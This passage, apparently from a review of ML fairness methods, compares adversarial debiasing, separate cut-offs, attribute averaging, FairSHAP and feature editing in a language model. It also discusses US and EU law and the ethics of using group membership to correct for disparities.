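Removing sex from a whole layer also lowered task AUC more than removing it from the output. When Parikh and colleagues aligned only the final scores on the Dutch dataset, they reached the same parity with an AUC of 0.81 instead of 0.71. The equalised-odds gap was still 0.26, so the conflict between parity and equalised odds remained. Someone who needs only one fair classifier and does not plan to share its internal layer has little reason to accept the larger loss in AUC.

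### Information that is present but unused

Parikh and colleagues conclude that being able to recover a person's group from a layer does not by itself explain unfairness. A layer may contain only task-relevant features and still reveal the group, because those features differ between groups.

Some of this information about sex is unavoidable. In the altered Adult data, a probe on a layer that held only each person's true label would predict sex with an AUC of about 0.62, because the base rates differ by 25 points. The probe result for class-conditional invariance was also 0.62. Making such a network reveal less about sex would mean making it reveal less about income. Probes restricted to people with the same label avoid this problem.

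The working-hours example, in which women average eight fewer hours than men, shows that a probe can establish little about reliance. Suppose hours are normally distributed with a standard deviation of eight in both groups.

| Numbers in the layer | Score | AUC of the best probe for sex | Change in score if A changes | Gap in average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | H | 0.76 | 0 | 8 |
| H and A | H | 1.00 | 0 | 8 |
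| H and A | H + 8A | 1.00 | 8 | 0 |
| H + 8A | H + 8A | 0.50 | 8 | 0 |

The models in the two middle rows have identical layers, so any probe would give the same result for both, but only one of them relies on sex. In the last row, the network combines hours and sex before the layer the probe examines. The probe finds nothing, even though the score relies on sex as much as in the row above.

To test for use, researchers have to change the information in the layer and see whether the output changes. Klochkov and colleagues describe one such test, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. It trains a linear probe and takes v, the direction in the layer along which the probe separates the two groups. It then measures how the network's output f changes when the layer's numbers h move slightly in that direction:

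sensitivity = (∂f/∂h) · v

If v pointed exactly along A, the sensitivity would be 0 for the score H and 8 for the score H + 8A, so the test would distinguish the two middle rows. In practice, the probe may also give some weight to hours, because hours help predict sex. Moving along v would then change hours too, and the model that ignores sex would appear to use it. The test is therefore most informative when researchers can separate the sensitive attribute from the features correlated with it, which is hardest in the datasets where compensation is most likely.

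## Other interventions and the law on using group membership

Adversarial debiasing does not control how a network uses group membership, so researchers have to test afterwards whether the network uses it to compensate. Other interventions determine this in advance. Some use the attribute openly, some remove its direct influence, and some change only the training data or a few internal features. The choice of intervention also matters legally, because US employment law restricts the use of group membership even to reduce a disparity.

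### Separate cut-offs

The most transparent method leaves the trained model unchanged and applies a different cut-off to each group's scores. In the working-hours example, the original score H − 2A is on average ten points lower for women than for men. Lowering the women's cut-off by ten points gives the same decisions as the score H + 8A, but anyone can see the size of the correction by comparing the two cut-offs.

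Separate cut-offs are the most accurate way to reach parity if the true probabilities are known, and they are easy to control. Lohaus and colleagues tried to shrink the parity gap by 80% on eight CelebA tasks. Separate cut-offs achieved this on all eight, but a network trained with a parity penalty did so on only one. Separate cut-offs can also be adjusted to a new target without retraining.

The main practical drawback is that the user must know each person's group when making the decision. Many organisations do not collect this information, and some may not lawfully use it.

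### Removing only the attribute's own influence

Grabowicz and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach. They want a model that ignores the sensitive attribute and uses every other feature exactly as much as before. Deleting the attribute and retraining does not achieve this, because the model can give more weight to proxies for it.

In their example, a lender's staff set interest rates by the rule β₀ − x₁ − z, where x₁ is the applicant's salary and z encodes race, with a higher value for White applicants. The data also include x₂, the wealth of the applicant's neighbourhood, whose correlation with race is r. A model trained on these decisions without race learns β₀ − x₁ − r·x₂, which is a form of redlining because it uses neighbourhood wealth as a proxy for race.

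Grabowicz and colleagues instead train the model with the attribute and then average it out:

new score(x) = Σₐ P(A = a) × f(x, a)

For each person, this method computes the score they would get as a member of each group, then averages those scores, weighted by each group's share of the population. The lender's rule becomes β₀ − x₁ minus a constant, which does not depend on the neighbourhood. This average provably minimises a loss that penalises any change in the combined influence of the other features.

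On COMPAS, Adult and the German credit data, the averaged models did not use the sensitive attribute, and the two features most correlated with it kept their original influence. Most of the other methods had smaller parity gaps but were significantly less accurate.

The method leaves a larger gap because it treats working hours as legitimate. With equal numbers of men and women, averaging turns H − 2A into H − 1, which reduces the gap from ten points to eight, and the remaining eight points come from working hours.

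### Comparing people with the same label

*Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues, 2021) keeps the adversarial approach but allows the network's internal layer to contain information about the unwanted feature, as long as it contains no more than the true label already does. This is the class-conditional invariance described in the previous section.

The method is designed for features that predict the label only because of how the data was collected. For example, a system that warns drivers about flooded roads needs photographs of dangerous conditions, which are taken at a special test site for safety. The location therefore predicts danger in the training data but not on real roads.

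A perfect classifier would detect the water and output the correct label. Its output would still be correlated with location in the training data, because the label is. An ordinary adversary would penalise this correlation and push the classifier away from the correct label. Among images with the same label, however, a perfect classifier's output does not vary, so it cannot be related to location. Reimers and colleagues prove this for the linear case.

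They tested the method on photographs of cats and dogs with dark or light fur. The link between species and fur colour varied across the training sets and was absent from the test photographs. Their method beat the same method without the condition in all eight training sets with a partial link. It beat training without debiasing in seven sets, but by at most 1.8 percentage points.

The comparison with earlier adversarial methods is less convincing. Reimers and colleagues tuned their own method on unbiased validation data but used published settings for its competitors. One competitor was a version of Zhang and colleagues' adversary that also receives the label, so some of their method's advantage may come from tuning or implementation rather than the new condition.

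The method is also a poor fit for many fairness problems. Reimers and colleagues give the example of predicting absence from work, where sex affects both the outcome, through pregnancy, and how the data were collected. Their proof assumes that the relevant signal determines the label exactly. In the earlier worked example, where the outcome was noisy, the best linear predictor under equalised odds still had a weight of −0.53 on the sensitive attribute. Conditioning on the label can therefore reduce the compensating use of that attribute without eliminating it.

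### Changing the training data

Attribution can guide an intervention as well as evaluate one. *FairSHAP* (Bian, 2025) first trains an ordinary model and matches each person in the training data with the most similar person in the other group who has the same label. It then uses Shapley values to measure how much each of the person's features contributes to |f(x, 1) − f(x, 0)|, the size of the model's reliance on the sensitive attribute. If a feature contributes at least 0.05, the method replaces its value with the matched person's value. Finally, it trains a new model on the altered data.

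The results below are averages over five test sets, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The last column is the share of training values that the method changed.

| Dataset | Reliance, before and after | Parity gap, before and after | Accuracy, before and after | Values changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.032, 0.027 | 0.181, 0.156 | 87.2%, 86.9% | 0.1% |
| COMPAS | 0.088, 0.063 | 0.155, 0.133 | 67.0%, 66.1% | 1.1% |
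| German credit | 0.079, 0.024 | 0.051, 0.030 | 66.5%, 66.3% | 1.6% |
| Taiwan credit default | 0.023, 0.021 | 0.034, 0.031 | 81.4%, 81.5% | 0.04% |

FairSHAP therefore reduced both reliance and the parity gap, which adversarial debiasing often does not do, though most of the gap remained on Adult. Bian also proves that the gap in average scores is at most the average reliance plus the distance between the two groups' distributions of other features. Where that distance is large, low reliance guarantees little about parity. On Adult, another method in the comparison, which removes linear correlations with sex from the other features, cut reliance to zero but left a parity gap of 0.182.

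The method is also slow on large datasets because it compares every person with everyone in the other group and then calculates Shapley values.

### Editing features inside a language model

A language model often needs to recognise groups, for example to understand that a name is usually a woman's. This becomes a problem when the model uses that knowledge where it is irrelevant. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether they could reduce stereotyping in Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model from Google, without damaging its ability to recognise groups.

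They asked the model to assign a race or gender to names, which tests recognition, and to 41 occupations, which tests stereotyping. An unbiased model would spread its answers for occupations evenly across groups, so they measured bias as the distance from an even split. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features, and set selected features to zero while the model answered.

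The best results came from features that had a large effect on the model's answers about names. Removing those for gender reduced occupational gender bias by 6.1% and slightly improved recognition. Removing those for race reduced racial bias by 34.2% but lowered recognition accuracy by 2.1%. Many of these features responded to formal or technical language rather than explicit mentions of a group.

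The edits were less predictable elsewhere. Racial bias fell for sheriffs and engineers but rose for janitors and carpenters. When Shan and Mueller applied the same approach to the education each occupation requires, bias rose by 75.5% because the model began to answer "Bachelor's degree" for almost everything. Choosing features by their correlation with education levels instead reduced the bias by 30.7%.

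These results support the distinction between a model containing information about a group and using it. But an even split across groups is a debatable standard for occupations, and the experiment does not show how the edited model would treat real job applicants.

### Equally fair models can affect different people

Two models can have the same accuracy and parity gap but make different decisions about individuals. Krco and colleagues tuned several debiasing methods to reach similar accuracy and fairness on each of five datasets, then identified the people for whom each method changed the decision. On every dataset, fewer than 9% of the people affected by at least one method were affected by all of them. This is a strict measure, since one unusual method can lower it, and any two methods may overlap more.

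Methods also differ in how many decisions they change. The table adds three datasets to the earlier results for Adult and COMPAS. Each figure is a share of all decisions, over ten runs with demographic parity as the criterion.

| Dataset | Adversarial: average run | Adversarial: every run | Separate cut-offs: average run | Separate cut-offs: every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 8.2% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
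| Credit default | 7.4% | 3.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Dutch census | 20.7% | 13.0% | 18.2% | 17.3% |

On the credit data, adversarial debiasing changed about seven times as many decisions as separate cut-offs did. With one method on Adult, over 37% of the changes did not help close the gap, because they either took a positive prediction away from a woman or gave one to a man.

The overall acceptance rate can differ too. On the Adult dataset, one method gave positive predictions to about 17% of people and another to about 9%, mainly because the second reached parity by lowering the men's rate to match the women's. An employer with a fixed number of vacancies could not use these two models interchangeably.

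Krco and colleagues recommend comparing candidate models by how many people each one affects, whether those people gain or lose, the resulting acceptance rates, which kinds of people are affected, and whether unfairness persists in smaller subgroups. If two models do equally well on the usual measures, the one that changes fewer decisions and does so consistently is easier to justify to the people affected.

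The source of the bias also matters. Ceccon and colleagues damaged training data and tested the resulting models on undamaged data. On Adult, removing 80% of the women raised the gap in true positive rates only from 0.08 to 0.09. Relabelling 20% of the high-earning women as low earners raised it to 0.21. The same relabelling had no significant effect on COMPAS, where the proxies for race are weaker. Collecting more data about a disadvantaged group may therefore achieve little if the labels are biased.

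### The US ban on group-specific cut-offs

Separate cut-offs are hard to use in US hiring, however well they perform. A 1991 amendment to Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, forbids employers to adjust scores, "use different cutoff scores for, or otherwise alter the results of" employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*, 2011). It makes no exception for employers who want to reduce a disparity.

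The ban covers selection for jobs and promotions, so it does not directly govern loans or bail. The provision also does not specify whether a machine-learning model's score counts as a test. If it does, separate cut-offs for men and women are plainly unlawful, and a formula such as H + 8A looks like an adjustment of scores because of sex. Under the statute's next, broader provision, an employer generally breaks the law if one of these characteristics was a motivating factor in an employment decision, whether or not there was a test.

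### Does the ban reach fair neural networks?

Lohaus and colleagues argue in three steps that using a network trained for parity can still be disparate treatment in the legal sense, even though the network contains no visible cut-offs and its user may never give it anyone's race or sex.

1. Inferring the characteristic is no defence. In *Hunt v. Cromartie* (1999), which concerned electoral districts, the plaintiffs argued that officials had used location as a proxy for race. A network that infers sex from a photograph is a more extreme case, since it judges people by their appearance.
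2. A network with a separate output for gender, which adds a correction based on that output, treats people differently by design. Courts also accept indirect evidence of disparate treatment, such as proof that similarly situated people outside the group received systematically better treatment. Here, people with similar uncorrected scores receive different decisions.
3. Some networks trained for parity make nearly the same decisions as this explicit network. If the legal test concerns a system's behaviour, the same conclusion should apply to them.

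The third step depends on evidence about the particular system, and Lohaus and colleagues do not have that evidence for adversarial debiasing. They expect the problem to be greatest when the ordinary model has a large gap and training strongly enforces parity. The theory also predicts the most compensating use under these conditions.

Lohaus and colleagues also describe a possible defence. People with similar uncorrected scores may not be similarly situated if the model learned those scores from biased labels. A woman with a score of 60 might be as well qualified as a man with a score of 65 if past managers underrated women. They think this defence would work only in very narrow circumstances, where the labels do not directly measure performance and are known to be biased.

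Legal scholars disagree about using group membership in algorithms. Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued in 2017 that designing a system to be non-discriminatory is safer than correcting its scores afterwards. Deborah Hellman argued in 2020 that using a protected characteristic at decision time can sometimes be acceptable, because disparate treatment depends on intent. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal*, finds no clear answer in existing law on whether an employer may use race in an algorithm to counteract the disparate impact of a race-blind version. But Bent argues that combining racial data with any fairness constraint shows an intention to treat races differently, even if the algorithm uses race only in training.

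Bent also argues that a person suffers different treatment if adding the constraint changes the decision about them. Lohaus and colleagues reply that retraining the same network with a new random seed also changes decisions. A plaintiff would therefore need to show a systematic difference between groups that exceeds this ordinary variation. Lohaus and colleagues take the middle position that legality depends on the system and the data, and they call for legislation that explicitly permits fairness methods.

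### Affirmative action or ordinary design?

Much of this debate depends on whether a race-aware algorithm is a form of affirmative action. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) expect courts to treat it as one and warn that this creates serious risks under constitutional equal protection, because the university admissions cases require individualised consideration and rule out fixed numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose. A term such as 8A is a fixed weight of this kind.

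Ho and Xiang do not conclude that algorithms should be blind to group membership. Stanford HAI, a research institute, describes their example of an Amazon recruitment model that did not distinguish between male and female applicants but learned to mark down applications that mentioned women's colleges. To find a legal basis for using group membership, Ho and Xiang looked to cases on government contracts, which had long allowed some explicit preferences by race and gender. This approach has become less promising since 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

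In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, Kim (2022) rejects the comparison between using race in model design and affirmative action. Affirmative action needs a demanding legal justification because it departs from equal treatment. Kim argues that not every use of race in designing a model is such a departure. To assume otherwise is to treat the original model as a neutral measure of merit, when it is the product of its designers' choices about data, labels and goals. On this view, removing a bias against Black applicants does not deprive White applicants of anything they were entitled to.

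Many models can be equally accurate, which supports part of Kim's argument. If an employer could have trained any of several models, a rejected applicant has no obvious claim to the one that would have accepted them. The argument works best when designers use race to find faulty labels or to choose between models that apply the same rule to everyone. It is harder to extend to compensating use, where the finished model applies a different rule to each group.

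### US policy since 2025

The disparate-impact doctrine gives employers a reason to close gaps between groups, but federal policy has recently moved against it. In the April 2025 executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its civil rights rules for organisations that receive its funding.

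An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so Title VII still prohibits employment practices with an unjustified disparate impact, and workers can still sue employers over them. But federal agencies are less likely to bring such cases, and the risk of lawsuits from members of majority groups has grown. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that these plaintiffs do not face a higher standard of proof in Title VII claims. A man rejected by a model that adds points for women could therefore sue under the same standard as a woman rejected by a model that subtracts them.

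This combination favours interventions that reduce a gap without relying on group membership, such as correcting faulty labels or dropping a feature that matters little to the job. It makes compensating use of group membership riskier, even when the employer did not intend it and has not tested for it.

### More latitude in Europe

Lohaus and colleagues note that European law gives more room to correct indirect discrimination, the rough equivalent of disparate impact. The EU's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, but Ceccon and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify how to do this.

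Checking for bias usually requires data about group membership, which European privacy law restricts for characteristics such as ethnicity, religion and health. Article 10 of the AI Act makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems, who may process such data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must limit access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

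These conditions suit adversarial debiasing better than separate cut-offs, because the provider can delete the sensitive attribute after training. They do not apply to sex or age, which are not specially protected categories. The exception covers only data processing, so a correction that treats individuals differently must still comply with equality law.

### Correction or unequal treatment?

The moral dispute over using group membership to compensate for differences in other features depends largely on why the groups differ. Suppose women work eight fewer hours a week than men because employers have refused them full-time jobs. A score based on hours then carries that discrimination into the next decision, and adding eight points to women's scores offsets it. If men and women instead preferred different hours, the eight points would be much harder to defend.

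Grabowicz and colleagues' method shows how much depends on this judgement. Although they call this kind of correction "reverse discrimination" when the group difference may be fair, they also consider a lender that uses salaries affected by racial discrimination. Their remedy is to correct each salary for the estimated effect of race before using it:

corrected salary = salary − θ(z − average z)

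Here θ is the effect of race on salary. The lender's final rule now uses race to offset a racial difference in another feature, which is compensating use. The correction depends on the judgement that the difference in salaries is unfair, which the lender cannot derive from the data.

The main objection is that the correction applies to individuals but is based on the average injustice to their group. Every woman gets the eight points, including those who never sought full-time work, and a man who was refused a full-time job gets nothing. In the earlier worked example, the decision depended only on group membership for 34% of people. People who lose out may have played no part in the original discrimination, and they can reasonably say that someone with the same record was treated better because of sex or race.

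A defender of the correction can answer that the uncorrected model also judges people by averages, since it treats hours the same way for everyone, even though two people with equal hours may have faced very different obstacles. Ideally, those obstacles would be measured directly, for instance by asking applicants whether they had been refused full-time work. Without that information, the correction will be wrong for some people, but leaving it out will be wrong for others.

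The case for correction also depends on what the labels record. If they record real outcomes, such as whether borrowers repaid their loans, a correction that approves more people who cannot repay may harm the group it is meant to help. If they record the opinions of prejudiced managers, the corrected model may be more accurate. The case is weakest when a method reaches parity mainly by rejecting more members of the advantaged group, because the people who suffered the injustice then gain little from the unequal treatment.
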